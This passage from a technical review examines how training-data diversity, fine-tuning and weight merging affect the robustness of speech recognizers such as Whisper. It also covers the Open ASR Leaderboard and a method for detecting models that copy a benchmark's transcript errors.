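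The English part of Common Voice did badly in Facebook's experiments, which seems to contradict the German result. This is probably because the other German corpora had either only about five voices or only seven hours of text, while the other English corpora had plenty of both. Adding voices seems to help a great deal when a corpus has very few, but not much when it already has hundreds.

### Adding new sources to a large pool

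Larger experiments can't control individual speakers, but they can compare adding more of the same mixture with adding data from a new source. In *OWLS*, Chen, Tian and colleagues (2025) trained one-billion-parameter multilingual recognizers on random samples of the OWSM pool of public corpora, from about 11,000 hours up to the full 180,000. They then added 180,000 hours of YouTube speech from YODAS. They tested each model on FLEURS, whose training sentences make up a small part of the pool.

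For many languages, the error stopped falling early. Error on Korean, Polish and Dutch fell little between 22,000 and 180,000 total hours, then fell a lot when the YouTube speech was added. Chen and colleagues conclude that "data scaling without additional diversity leads to quickly saturated performance."

This result is the best evidence in speech recognition that adding a new source can help where adding more of the old ones does not. No model was trained on 360,000 hours of the original mixture, but results had already levelled off as that mixture grew, so a large gain from such a model is unlikely. The comparison does not control for hours per language, though. The total doubled, but the hours of any one language may have grown by much more. Korean, for example, came mostly from one corpus of 960 hours. Recognition of some languages also got worse as the original mixture grew, which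 Chen and colleagues attribute to interference between similar languages, such as Chinese and Cantonese.

A pool of many corpora can also contain hours that add nothing. Tian, Peng and colleagues (2024) found that the 25 corpora in the OWSM pool differed in transcript style and that some transcripts left out parts of the recording (*On the Effects of Heterogeneous Data Sources on Speech-to-Text Foundation Models*). They transcribed the clips with an existing OWSM model and discarded those where its output differed most from the transcript.

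To decide how much to discard, they trained small trial models on samples of nearly every corpus. Some filtering helped in 20 of 33 trials. They discarded 5% of most corpora, but 15% of LibriSpeech, 35% of GigaSpeech and 45% of WenetSpeech, a Chinese corpus, because these three had long recordings with untranscribed gaps. They also used a language model to restore punctuation and capitals. Then they retrained a 367-million-parameter recognizer on the remaining data, which was 27,000 hours (15%) smaller.

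The average WER on nine English test sets stayed at 8.5%, and in other languages it rose from 16.9% to 17.0%. Speech translation improved, as did recognition of long recordings, where the old model had learned to skip passages. On long GigaSpeech recordings, the error fell from 17.8% to 13.9%.

So 27,000 hours contributed nothing to recognition of short English clips. This shows that hours can be redundant and that bad transcripts do specific damage. It isn't evidence that mixing corpora hurts, because Tian and colleagues removed the worst clips from each corpus without removing any corpus entirely. The experiments that show harm from mixing itself come from image recognition.

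### What made CLIP robust

Speech researchers took the definition of effective robustness from work on images, along with the claim that broad training data causes it. That claim rests largely on studies of CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million captioned images from the web. CLIP lost about 6 points of accuracy on ImageNetV2, while ordinary ImageNet classifiers lost 12.

In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) considered five possible causes of CLIP's robustness: the size of the training set, its content, the captions used in training, the text prompts used in testing, and the contrastive loss, which trains the model to match images with their captions.

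To test captions, they needed images that had both captions and ordinary labels. They traced 463,622 ImageNet photographs back to Flickr and recovered the owners' titles, descriptions and tags. They trained one network on the images and captions in the manner of CLIP, and trained the same network as an ordinary classifier on the same images and labels.

The caption model got 31.5% right on ImageNet and 24.0% on ImageNetV2, while a classifier trained on 30% of the images got 29.3% and 23.1%. The two kinds of model followed about the same trend line, and neither came near CLIP's robustness.

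Next they took YFCC-15M, a set of 15 million captioned Flickr images on which CLIP-style training does give robustness, and removed nearly all the language. They pre-trained a network on the images alone, then fine-tuned it as a classifier on the 11% of images whose captions contained the name of exactly one ImageNet category.

| Training on YFCC-15M | ImageNet accuracy (%) | Average accuracy on shifted tests (%) |
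|---|---|---|
| CLIP, with all captions | 37.9 | 19.9 |
| Images alone, then labels found by word matching | 35.7 | 18.8 |

The version trained without captions was nearly as accurate as the one trained with them, and about as robust. Changing the test prompts in over a hundred ways made no meaningful difference, and contrastive methods trained on ImageNet images gave little or no effective robustness. Fang and colleagues conclude that the more diverse training data is the main cause of the robustness.

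*Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) showed that training on YFCC images gives more robustness than training on ImageNet images, whatever the training method. It described the YFCC images as more diverse but did not measure diversity. For size, it relied mostly on earlier findings that models trained on random subsets of a training set stay on the same trend line. *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (2023) still called the source of CLIP's robustness an open question.

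### When mixing sources dilutes robustness

If diversity were the cause, combining two web collections should beat using either one alone. *Quality Not Quantity* (Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) tested this with CLIP models trained on six sources of 5 to 15 million captioned images each. The sources included Flickr, Wikipedia, Reddit, the stock-photo site Shutterstock, and LAION, which draws on web pages in general.

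No source was best on every test set. Shutterstock did best on sketches, and Reddit gave the most effective robustness on photographs of objects in odd positions and settings. On ImageNetV2, all six sources lay on the same line.

They then trained on 7.5 million Flickr images mixed with 7.5 million from LAION, to match the size of a 15-million-image set from either source alone. The trend line for the mixture lay between the lines for the two sources, and using all 30 million images gave the same line. As they changed the proportions, the line moved smoothly from one source's to the other's. On each test, a model trained on a mixture was always less robust than one trained only on the better source for that test.

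A simple mathematical model reproduces this. Suppose a classifier has to sort points into two classes, and each dataset is described by the direction θ along which the classes differ. On a scale much like the logit, a classifier's accuracy on the shifted test is then proportional to its accuracy on the reference test, with slope

slope(θ) = [cos(θ₂, θ) · ρ₂] / [cos(θ₁, θ) · ρ₁]

where θ is the direction of the training data, θ₁ and θ₂ are those of the reference and shifted tests, and ρ₁ and ρ₂ measure how clearly the classes separate in each test. The cosines measure resemblance. The number of training examples cancels out, so more of the same data moves a model along its line and never off it.

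For a mixture, θ is the average of the two sources' directions, weighted by their shares. If we multiply the top and bottom of the fraction by the length of θ, each becomes a weighted average of its values for the two sources, so the mixture's slope must lie between the two sources' slopes. In an invented example where one source gives 3/5 = 0.60 and the other gives 6/7.5 = 0.80, an equal mixture gives 4.5/6.25 = 0.72.

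In this model, only the training data's resemblance to each test matters, so breadth has no value of its own. A mixture resembles each test about as well as its sources do on average. Mixing can still be useful when the test isn't known in advance, since no single source was best on all four shifted tests. Thao Nguyen and colleagues recommend giving more weight to the better sources rather than sampling evenly from everything available.

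### From images to speech

Speech results so far don't look like dilution, but they measure error rather than effective robustness. Facebook's model trained on five corpora had a lower error on unseen video and on CHiME-6 than any model trained on one of them, but it also had about 2 to 55 times as many hours of training data. A mixture can lower the error everywhere and still fall on a line between those of its component corpora. Researchers could test for dilution by training several recognizers on each corpus and on mixtures, with hours held equal, and drawing the lines.

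A caption also differs from a transcript in that it only describes roughly what is in a picture, while a transcript is the output a recognizer has to produce. Fang and colleagues could discard almost all of the caption text and lose about two points, but unfamiliar text had accounted for part of the LibriSpeech model's deficit on Facebook's videos. The finding that language contributes little to robustness therefore has no counterpart in speech.

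Both image studies also used ImageNet as their only reference test set, so Zhouxing Shi and colleagues' objection to using a single reference applies to them as well as to the Whisper comparison.

Adding more data of the same kind may affect speech recognizers differently from image classifiers. Models trained on random subsets of ImageNet stayed on the trend line, but when Yong and colleagues trained a recognizer on more hours of a single American voice, it improved on American speech and not at all on foreign accents.

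Thao Nguyen and colleagues justify their small scale by noting that CLIP models trained on 15 million images or fewer fall on the same trend line as OpenAI's, which were trained on 400 million. Small speech experiments lack comparable evidence, and network size can change their results. In the OWLS study, growing the network from 0.25 to 9 billion parameters cut the average WER on six English test sets from 12.1% to 6.3% with no new audio. Adding the 180,000 hours of YouTube speech to the training data of an 18-billion-parameter model left its error unchanged on an English and a Chinese benchmark and lowered it by 0.3 points on a Japanese one and 0.2 on a Korean one. The original pool already contained training data from all four benchmarks, so a new source had little to add there. The large gains on FLEURS came from a 1-billion-parameter network.

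## Fine-tuning a broadly trained recognizer on one domain

Small amounts of in-domain data can greatly improve a broadly trained recognizer, as Google found with 10 hours of telephone speech and Facebook with one hour of video. Later studies, mostly on Whisper, have measured how such tuning affects accuracy on other kinds of speech, and in several of them the tuned model did worse there than the original.

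### How fine-tuning overwrites other domains

In fine-tuning, as in any training, the network processes a clip, the training program checks how much probability it gave to the reference transcript, and each trainable weight moves slightly in the direction that would have raised that probability. Over a tuning set D, training lowers

L(θ) = −(1/|D|) Σ log p(y | x; θ)

where x is a clip in D, y is its transcript and θ stands for the network's weights. The same weights also handle phone calls, accents and other languages, but only clips from D count in the sum. A change that ruins the model on phone calls therefore costs nothing if it helps on D. Researchers call the resulting damage catastrophic forgetting.

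The network learns the sound of D's microphones and rooms, its vocabulary, and its transcribers' habits, such as whether they write "um" or spell out numbers. Some of this is useful on other speech and some only on D. Both count equally toward the score on a test set from the same domain, so that score can't distinguish them.

This is why Radford and colleagues object to tuning a recognizer for every dataset. They cite the image model, which gained 9.2 points on ImageNet after fine-tuning but did not improve on other datasets. Fine-tuning a speech recognizer on one dataset often makes it less accurate on others.

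Full fine-tuning updates every weight. A cheaper method, low-rank adaptation or LoRA, freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to some of the weight matrices:

W′ = W + BA

If W is 1,280 by 1,280, as in Whisper's large models, and the rank is 8, then B is 1,280 by 8 and A is 8 by 1,280. Together, B and A contain 20,480 numbers, compared with 1.6 million in W. An operator can later switch the addition off to recover the original model, or merge it into W permanently.

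### Breadth from audio without transcripts

Wav2vec 2.0 is trained first on untranscribed audio and then on transcribed audio, so the data can be diverse at either stage. In *Robust wav2vec 2.0*, Hsu, Sriram and colleagues (2021) pre-trained the network on every combination of three kinds of untranscribed audio: LibriSpeech audiobooks, TED talks and phone calls. They then fine-tuned each of the seven resulting networks separately on 10 hours of transcribed speech from each source, which gave 21 recognizers.

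Pre-training on untranscribed audio from the test domain reduced error even when the transcribed audio came from another domain. A network trained only on audiobooks had 36.5% error on phone calls. Adding phone calls to its pre-training data, while keeping the same 10 hours of transcribed audiobooks, cut this to 16.1%.

Hsu and colleagues then pre-trained a larger network on about 60,000 hours of audiobooks, 2,300 hours of phone calls and 700 hours of Common Voice. They fine-tuned one copy on all of LibriSpeech and another on Switchboard. The table shows how both copies perform on phone calls, alongside Likhomanenko and colleagues' LibriSpeech model, which had no pre-training. The last column, (a − b) / (a − c), is the share of the gap between the model without pre-training and the copy fine-tuned on Switchboard that pre-training closed.

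| Phone test set | LibriSpeech model, no pre-training (a) | Pre-trained, LibriSpeech transcripts (b) | Pre-trained, Switchboard transcripts (c) | Gap closed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RT-03 | 27.5 | 13.0 | 7.7 | 73.2 |
| Switchboard | 19.3 | 9.8 | 4.9 | 66.0 |
| CallHome | 26.4 | 14.6 | 9.9 | 71.5 |

These shares overstate the effect of the phone audio alone, because the model in the first column also wasn't trained on the 60,000 hours of audiobooks and had a different design. In the smaller experiments, where even the baseline had some pre-training, the share was still at least 73%. A language model built from phone transcripts also helped every recognizer in the table. Radford and colleagues tested what appears to be the same LibriSpeech-tuned model without a language model, and its error on Switchboard and CallHome was 9 to 10 points higher.

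Hsu and colleagues also tested the 21 smaller recognizers on three domains absent from both training stages. The next table gives results for the seven that were fine-tuned on 10 hours of LibriSpeech.

| Untranscribed audio | Hours (approx.) | WSJ | Common Voice | VoxPopuli |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TED talks | 450 | 9.9 | 34.5 | 16.7 |
| Audiobooks | 960 | 9.2 | 31.5 | 18.5 |
| Phone calls | 2,300 | 12.8 | 43.1 | 24.7 |
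| Talks and audiobooks | 1,410 | 8.0 | 27.3 | 14.4 |
| Talks and phone calls | 2,750 | 9.8 | 32.0 | 16.7 |
| Audiobooks and phone calls | 3,260 | 8.7 | 28.3 | 16.2 |
| All three | 3,710 | 8.4 | 27.1 | 15.4 |

The amount of training audio doesn't explain the ranking. The recognizer trained only on phone calls had 2,300 hours of audio and did worst on all three tests, and the one trained on talks and audiobooks beat the one trained on audiobooks and phone calls with less than half as much audio. Training on two domains usually worked better than training on either one alone, but adding the third helped little and slightly hurt results on WSJ and VoxPopuli. Phone audio may have helped least on these tests because its frequency range is narrow.

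In another experiment, Hsu and colleagues pre-trained on 450 hours of audio, varying the mixture of talks and audiobooks, then fine-tuned on 10 hours of talks and tested on audiobooks. Pre-training on talks alone gave an error of 23.1%. Replacing a quarter of the talks with audiobooks lowered it to 16.0%, and replacing three quarters lowered it to 14.2%, but audiobooks alone gave 15.7%. They conclude that pre-training should include some audio from both the domain that supplies the transcripts and the domain where the recognizer will be used.

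Breadth can therefore come from untranscribed audio, which is far cheaper to collect, but a lot of it is needed. Continuing to pre-train the talks model on 10 hours of audiobooks lowered its error only from 23.1% to 21.8%, and it took 960 hours to reach 13.9%. The transcripts used for fine-tuning also affected the large network. The copy tuned on Switchboard had half the error of the LibriSpeech copy on Switchboard calls, but on Common Voice its error was 22.5%, against 15.3% for the LibriSpeech copy.

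### What tuned Whisper models lost

Whisper was trained on a broad range of transcribed audio, so fine-tuning it on one domain replaces that supervision with a narrower kind. Three studies give error rates before and after fine-tuning, on the target data and on other data. Qian, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Learn and Don't Forget*, fine-tuned Whisper large-v3 on Irish, a language it did not support. Carvalho, Teixeira and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the potential and limitations of Model Merging for Multi-Domain Adaptation*, fine-tuned the same model on ten corpora of European Portuguese. Gündüz (2026), in *Winning the Leaderboard, Losing the Distribution*, fine-tuned the turbo version on Turkish speech, over half of it from podcasts, to do well on a public leaderboard.

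| Model, method and tuning data | Test speech | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large-v3, all weights, 12 hours of Irish | Irish (target) | 110.4 | 43.7 |
| | LibriSpeech | 3.7 | 8.8 |
| | Artie | 5.6 | 13.0 |
| | TED-LIUM | 4.0 | 4.2 |
| Large-v3, all weights, 350 hours of European Portuguese | The ten tuning corpora (target) | 15.6 | 8.5 |
| | Five other European Portuguese corpora | 25.2 | 17.7 |
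| | Brazilian Portuguese | 22.2 | 27.0 |
| | English benchmarks | 7.2 | 8.8 |
| Turbo, LoRA, 997 hours of Turkish | MediaSpeech, media recordings (target) | 12.2 | 9.0 |
| | Private set of noisy recordings | 11.9 | 12.8 |
| | FLEURS Turkish, clean | 6.6 | 9.2 |

Fine-tuning Whisper on twelve hours of read Irish more than doubled its error on LibriSpeech and Artie but hardly changed it on TED talks. The tuned model appears to have learned Irish under Whisper's label for English, which may have added to its errors on English. Error on Spanish FLEURS also rose, from 2.8% to 4.1%.

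Fine-tuning can raise or lower accuracy on speech similar to the tuning data. Tuning on European Portuguese lowered the error on African and Asian varieties of Portuguese from 29.0% to 24.0% but raised it on Brazilian Portuguese. Tuning on Irish hurt Welsh, a related language, more than any other language tested, raising its error from 27.5% to 96.8%. Qian and colleagues estimated which weights matter most for each language and found that Irish shares more of them with Welsh than with English or Spanish. Irish and Welsh need different output from these shared weights, whereas varieties of Portuguese also share most of their words, so tuning on one can help with another.

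Tuning on 997 hours of speech made the Turkish model worse on the FLEURS test, even though those hours included 8.3 hours of FLEURS and Gündüz stopped training where the error on FLEURS development data was lowest. Another group at his university had built the test from 100 sentences in 20 versions, with added noise, codec compression or both. Averaged over the 20 versions, the error rose from 10.9% to 13.5%, with a 95% interval of 1.1 to 4.2 points for the difference. A later model tuned on a more varied mixture had an error of 12.2%, and one tuned mainly on synthetic news speech had 15.3%. These models were built from one another and differ in more than their data, so the ordering is only suggestive.

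Fine-tuning can damage a recognizer's performance in other languages without raising its error on an English benchmark. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (Zolkepli, 2026) tested a Malay version of Whisper large-v2 made by the developer Mesolitica. Its error on LibriSpeech was 3.5%, compared with 4.5% for the original model. But on 58 languages from FLEURS, the character error rate for a typical language rose from 9.7% to 105.1%. Zolkepli did not specify the language for the models, so some of those errors may be whole sentences in the wrong language.

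### Validation data from the wrong place

Gündüz had made a validation set to predict results on the noisy recordings, but it did not reveal the problem. Its 120 clips came from the same in-house pool of broadcasts as some of the training data. On those clips, the more varied Turkish version had 7.5% error, compared with 7.8% for unmodified large-v3 and 8.0% for unmodified turbo. But on the 20-condition FLEURS test, it did 1.3 points worse than turbo.

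A bigger sample didn't solve this. Gündüz later tuned large-v3, and the tuned model beat the original by 3.3 points on 4,181 clips held back from one of the training corpora but tied with it on the full FLEURS test. He advises choosing models using at least one test set that someone else collected independently of the training data. This is sound advice, but he admits he didn't fully follow it, because he also used FLEURS development data to decide when to stop training large-v3.

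### Fine-tuning that caused no loss

Forgetting is common but not inevitable. The Portuguese model improved by 7.6 points on average across five unseen corpora from the same country, but got worse on Brazilian speech and English. The original Whisper had a 25.2% error rate on those five corpora, which left a lot of room for improvement, and the ten tuning corpora were quite varied.

The most careful example comes from Kazakh. Gündüz used LoRA to tune Whisper and a one-billion-parameter version of Meta's MMS on 12.5 hours of volunteers' recordings from one corpus, then tested both on the corpus's other five kinds of speech. Neither model had seen the corpus in pre-training. The table gives the change in WER in percentage points; negative values are improvements.

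| Unseen speech | Whisper | MMS |
|---|---|---|
| Parliament | −10.0 | −3.5 |
| Television news | +1.8 | −4.4 |
| Radio | +3.6 | −3.4 |
| Talk shows | +6.6 | −1.5 |
| Podcasts | +6.7 | −2.9 |
| All five | +2.2 | −3.5 |

The overall figures were consistent across three training runs for each model. Whisper improved on prepared speeches, which resemble the tuning data most, and got steadily worse as the speech became more spontaneous. MMS improved on all types of speech.

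Gündüz suspects Whisper's decoder, which can specialize in the wording of the tuning data. MMS has no such decoder and predicts letters directly from the sound. *Towards Rehearsal-Free Multilingual ASR* (2024) gives some support for this suspicion. Whisper still forgot Chinese when it was tuned on Uyghur with its encoder frozen, so changing the decoder alone can cause forgetting. But MMS and Whisper also differ in pre-training and in how much room each had to improve at Kazakh. Gündüz did not freeze one part of Whisper at a time, which would have been a more direct test.

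### Mixing, adapters and penalties

If the tuning data includes general speech, the training loss covers other domains too. *AS-ASR* (2025) tuned the smallest English Whisper model on a mix of TED talks and recordings of people with aphasia, a language disorder. Recognition of aphasic speech improved substantially, and the error on TED-LIUM stayed about the same, at 11.7% before tuning and 11.6% after. Because the tuning data included TED talks, this result can't show whether the model kept its accuracy on other kinds of speech.

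Mixing even a small set of old recordings into fine-tuning helps. Vander Eeckt and Van hamme (2022), in *Weight Averaging*, trained a small recognizer on American speech from Common Voice and then tuned it on five other English dialects in turn. Its final error averaged 15.3% over all six dialects, and 14.2% when they kept 2,000 old clips and mixed them into each round.

The order of the training data also matters. *Subtitle-Aligned Fine-Tuning of Whisper for Swiss German ASR* (2026) reports a full fine-tune on 1,367 hours of speech, beginning with 785 hours of parliamentary speech and television entertainment. That first stage cut the error on a test of Swiss German dialects from 28.6% to 25.6%. Training next on documentaries and YouTube raised it to 26.4%, and a second pass over all the data, shuffled together, brought it back to 25.6%.

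The training clips should also vary in length. *Fine-tuning Whisper on Low-Resource Languages for Real-World Applications* (2024) found that tuning Whisper large-v2 only on single sentences damaged its ability to time captions and made it worse than the original model on unseen long recordings. Tuning on long recordings assembled from varied pieces nearly restored its performance.

LoRA leaves the original weights intact, so the recognizer loses no accuracy on other speech if LoRA is switched off there. The operator therefore has to know which kind of speech is coming in. LoRA is also less accurate than full tuning on the target. In Qian and colleagues' tests, it had 54.8% error on Irish against 43.7% for full tuning, and 14.0% against 11.4% on Asturian. Gündüz merged his adapters into the weights, so his Turkish results show that LoRA does not prevent forgetting when it stays on. It may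 still do less harm than full tuning. In *S-DiverSe* (2026), full tuning on TORGO, a corpus of disordered speech, raised Whisper large-v3's error above 100% on disordered Spanish speech recorded in everyday conditions, and LoRA generalized better.

Another approach, elastic weight consolidation, updates all the weights but penalizes changes to the ones that matter most for an old task:

L(θ) = L_new(θ) + λ Σᵢ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

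Here θᵢ* is the original value of weight i, Fᵢ estimates how much the old task depends on that weight, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Qian and colleagues estimated F from English speech. The penalty raised Irish error from 43.7% to 46.7% but lowered LibriSpeech error from 8.8% to 5.4%, reversing about two thirds of the increase caused by fine-tuning. Welsh error was still 78.7%, and estimating F from Welsh lowered it only to 66.1%.

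### Averaging old and new weights

The cheapest remedy needs no old data and no change to training. Vander Eeckt and Van hamme tuned the recognizer in the ordinary way and then averaged its weights with those it had before:

θ = (1 − η) θ_old + η θ_new

Setting η = 1/t after the t-th dialect gives every dialect's model equal weight in the final average. The average error over six dialects fell from 15.3% to 13.7%, which was lower than the error from storing 2,000 clips. Using a separate model for each dialect, the practical lower limit on error, gave 13.1%. On American speech, the first dialect, the averaged model had 17.2% error, about the same as the 17.3% before any tuning, while plain fine-tuning had raised it to 19.4%.

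Averaging loses more accuracy when the tasks differ more. In a sequence of five languages ending in Russian, plain fine-tuning raised the error on American English from 17.3% to 59.4%, while averaging held it to 21.2%. But the averaged model had 15.5% error on Russian, compared with 11.0% for plain fine-tuning. Averaging depends on the two sets of weights being close enough that the weights between them also work, which is usually the case when one model is a fine-tuned copy of the other.

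Carvalho and colleagues tried the idea at Whisper's scale, tuning a separate copy of large-v3 on each of the ten Portuguese corpora and combining the copies in 11 ways. A plain average of the ten copies and the original had 11.3% error on the tuning domains, compared with 15.6% for the original and 8.5% for joint tuning. Outside those domains, its error was 7.1% on English and 21.6% on Brazilian Portuguese, both slightly lower than the original's.

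A more elaborate method, TSV-M, computes the weight change τ = θ_tuned − θ_original for each fine-tuned copy. It splits each change into components, keeps the strongest, adjusts them to reduce interference between copies, and adds the result to the original weights. Error was 9.4% on the tuning domains and 16.1% on unseen European Portuguese, where joint tuning gave 17.7%. English error stayed at 7.2%. Error on 21 FLEURS languages rose from 12.1% to 13.5%, compared with 16.3% after joint tuning.

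Some of this advantage probably comes from gentler training. Carvalho and colleagues tuned the separate copies for three passes, and the joint model for ten passes at five times the learning rate. They did not test joint tuning with the gentler settings. The choice of merging method also matters. A method called TIES lost about as much on English as joint tuning did, although in *Rare Word Recognition and Translation Without Fine-Tuning via Task Vector* (2025) it preserved Whisper's performance on Chinese better than the alternatives on most tests.

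Gündüz tried five mixtures of the original large-v3 and the version he had tuned on 875 hours of more varied Turkish, but mixing did not help. Error on his main held-out set rose steadily as the share of the original grew. The tuned version already matched the original on FLEURS, at 8.3% error, so there was no loss to recover. Averaging three saved checkpoints from the same training run worked better, with 8.2% error on FLEURS and 17.0% on the held-out set, where the original had 20.3%. This model differed from the failed one in its larger network, broader data and checkpoint averaging, so the cause of the recovery is unclear.

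### Where in-domain data wins

Not fine-tuning a broad model also has a drawback. Radford and colleagues compared untuned Whisper with multilingual systems pretrained on untranscribed speech and then fine-tuned on each benchmark's transcripts. The table gives the average WER on Multilingual LibriSpeech, which contains audiobook recordings, and on the multilingual part of VoxPopuli, a corpus of European Parliament speech.

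| System | Multilingual LibriSpeech | VoxPopuli |
|---|---|---|
| VP-10K, fine-tuned | | 15.3 |
| XLS-R, fine-tuned | 10.9 | 10.6 |
| mSLAM, fine-tuned | 9.7 | 9.1 |
| Maestro, fine-tuned | | 8.1 |
| Whisper, zero-shot | 7.3 | 13.6 |

Whisper outperformed the fine-tuned systems on audiobooks, but on parliamentary speech the best fine-tuned system made about 40% fewer errors than Whisper. Radford and colleagues suggest two reasons. The fine-tuned systems were pre-trained on a lot of untranscribed speech of this kind, and VoxPopuli has about ten times as much transcribed speech per language as the 10 hours in Multilingual LibriSpeech. The first reason is consistent with what Hsu and colleagues found on phone calls. Spelling and formatting may also account for some of the gap, because only the fine-tuned systems were trained on the corpus's transcripts, and Radford and colleagues used only a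 simple text-cleaning step for languages other than English.

A hundred hours per language was enough to beat Whisper here and ten was not, but the amount needed depends on how well the broad model already performs. Ten hours of Irish would almost always be worth having, because Whisper's word error rate on Irish was above 100%. For languages Whisper already supports, the gain can be small. *Whisper-Based Speech Transcription from Videos Across Multiple Languages for Cross-Cultural Understanding* (2026) describes tuning on 10 hours or less for each of seven languages. The tuned models at first did worse than the original model's 29.7% error rate, and they reached 26.0% only after the researchers capped the output length to stop runaway text.

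Fine-tuning on text from a new domain sometimes harms recognition in the original domain less than fine-tuning on audio. *Closing the Speech-Text Gap with Limited Audio for Effective Domain Adaptation* (2026) adapted a recognizer built on a large language model to banking conversations. Tuning on banking audio with its transcripts improved recognition of banking conversations but worsened it in the original domain. Tuning on banking text, alone or mixed with a little audio, also improved recognition of banking conversations and did less damage in the original domain.

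## Recognizers of 2025 and 2026 on public and unseen test sets

Fine-tuning on a corpus improves a recognizer's accuracy on that corpus and often reduces it elsewhere, so a ranking of recognizers is hard to interpret without knowing their training data. Hugging Face, which hosts machine-learning models and datasets, launched the main public ranking, the Open ASR Leaderboard, in September 2023. *Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) explains how the leaderboard works and gives the standings on 27 March 2026, when it compared 86 systems from 26 organizations. It ranks models by average error, whether or not they were trained on data from the test corpora.

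### The leaderboard's tests and leaders

The main English track has eight test sets, and nearly all their clips are under 30 seconds long. The sets are LibriSpeech test-clean and test-other, TED-LIUM, VoxPopuli, AMI meetings, GigaSpeech (audiobooks, podcasts and YouTube), SPGISpeech (financial meetings) and five hours of Earnings-22 (company earnings calls). A program based on Whisper's normalizer cleans the text. A model's score is the unweighted average of its eight error rates, so LibriSpeech makes up a quarter of the score.

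Test-clean no longer separates the models. Codesota's *Word error rate, ranked*, a third-party copy of the standings, describes it as saturated, with word error rates near 1% to 2%. In an earlier regression by Likhomanenko and colleagues, test-clean had no weight in predicting errors on online video.

In March 2026, Cohere's Transcribe led with an average of 5.42%, and the top ten models were within 0.63 points of each other. OpenAI's Whisper large-v3 averaged 7.44%. Transcribe has probably lost the lead since. According to gmagazine, IBM's Granite Speech 4.1 2B reached 5.33% five weeks after Transcribe's release, and two other models have lower figures.

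Seven of the eight test sets, all but Earnings-22, come from corpora that also have public training data. A model trained on that data gets an in-domain score on those seven sets. The original Whisper used none of that data, so its scores there are zero-shot.

This difference could be as large as the gap between Cohere and Whisper. On AMI headset recordings, Polok and colleagues' model, trained without AMI data, had an error rate about 16 points higher than Chan and colleagues' model, which was trained with it. The two models differ in other ways, but a 16-point gap on one of eight test sets changes the average by two points.

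Srivastav and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out that models were trained on the test sets. They rely on two partial safeguards. Testing on many datasets makes an unusually good score on any one of them easier to notice, and each track includes at least one dataset whose licence forbids commercial use, which should discourage companies from training on it. For the main English track, that dataset is TED-LIUM. The licence covers the corpus, but TED talks are also widely available on the web, so the developers of Whisper and OLMoASR searched their training transcripts for overlap with it.

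### Short clips and long recordings

A separate track tests models on English recordings longer than 30 seconds, from TED-LIUM, two sets of earnings calls and the CORAAL interviews with speakers of African American Language. The table gives the average WER for models that Srivastav and colleagues list in both tracks.

| Model | Open model | Short clips | Long recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohere Transcribe | Yes | 5.42 | 9.73 |
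| Nvidia Canary-Qwen 2.5B | Yes | 5.63 | 11.2 |
| ElevenLabs Scribe v2 | No | 5.83 | 7.32 |
| AssemblyAI Universal 3 Pro | No | 6.21 | 8.34 |
| Nvidia Parakeet TDT 0.6B v3 | Yes | 6.32 | 10.7 |
| Speechmatics Enhanced | No | 6.91 | 8.80 |
| RevAI Fusion | No | 7.12 | 9.54 |
| Distil-Whisper large-v3.5 | Yes | 7.21 | 11.7 |
| Nvidia Parakeet CTC 1.1B | Yes | 7.40 | 12.9 |
| Whisper large-v3 | Yes | 7.44 | 11.2 |
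| Whisper large-v3-turbo | Yes | 7.83 | 11.0 |

Canary-Qwen's 1.8-point lead over Whisper large-v3 on short clips disappears on long recordings, where both have 11.2% error. Cohere's model drops from first on short clips to fifth on long recordings, behind four commercial services. Whisper turbo is last of the eleven recognizers on short clips but ahead of Canary-Qwen on long recordings.

Unfamiliar speech is only one possible reason for the change in rankings. Long recordings also test how a program cuts up the audio and how much context the model can use. Srivastav and colleagues suggest that the commercial services may have been tuned for this kind of speech, but the companies keep their training data secret.

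The long-recording averages also depend heavily on the choice of test sets. RevAI Fusion's error on long recordings was 5.04% in the earlier edition of the leaderboard covered by The Decoder's *Open ASR Leaderboard tests more than 60 speech recognition models*. By March 2026 it was 9.54%. The service may have changed, but more likely the track gained a harder test set, probably CORAAL.

Some models built on Whisper beat it on short clips but not on long recordings. Distil-Whisper, which pairs Whisper's encoder with a newly trained decoder, is 0.2 points better than large-v3 on short clips and 0.5 points worse on long ones.

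### Copying a benchmark's mistakes

In *Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models*, Lebryk, Ayllon and colleagues (2026) describe a way to detect, without knowing a model's training data, whether it has adapted to a benchmark. They looked for places where the benchmark's transcript is wrong. A recognizer that follows the audio should differ from the transcript there, so one that often matches it has learned something about the benchmark. The researchers, who work at the voice technology company Hume AI, tested 11 open models.

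VoxPopuli's English transcripts contain many errors. One study looked for them by running four recognizers on the test clips and marking every place where all four disagreed with the transcript in the same way. It marked 1,113 errors in 745 clips, affecting about 3% of the words. In a subset corrected by hand, 93% of the marked errors were also in the human corrections. To score one of the four recognizers, the study used the places where the other three agreed.

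*Measuring benchmark optimization in speech recognition*, by Lebryk, Bezzam and Baird, describes a clip in which the speaker says "more than one thousand six hundred amendments" but the reference transcript has "more than 1 amendments". Four of the 11 models wrote "1" or "one". A recognizer is unlikely to make this error from the audio alone.

The table gives the share of marked errors that each model reproduced. The second column is for European Parliament recordings from June 2026, which the researchers collected in the same way as VoxPopuli and which are more recent than any of the models' training data. For the third column, they added eight seconds of ordinary conversation to the end of each VoxPopuli clip.

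| Model | VoxPopuli (%) | Parliament, June 2026 (%) | VoxPopuli with conversation added (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohere Transcribe | 30 | 12 | 6 |
| Nvidia Canary-Qwen 2.5B | 23 | 15 | 5 |
| IBM Granite Speech 4.1 2B | 21 | 12 | 20 |
| Higgs Audio v3 8B | 21 | 17 | 3 |
| Microsoft Phi-4 Multimodal | 19 | 19 | 5 |
| Nvidia Parakeet TDT 0.6B v2 | 18 | 12 | 6 |
| Qwen3-ASR 0.6B | 9 | 9 | 4 |
| Moonshine Streaming | 6 | 10 | 4 |
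| Voxtral Mini 3B | 4 | 13 | 3 |
| Kimi-Audio 7B | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Whisper large-v3 | 2 | 7 | 2 |

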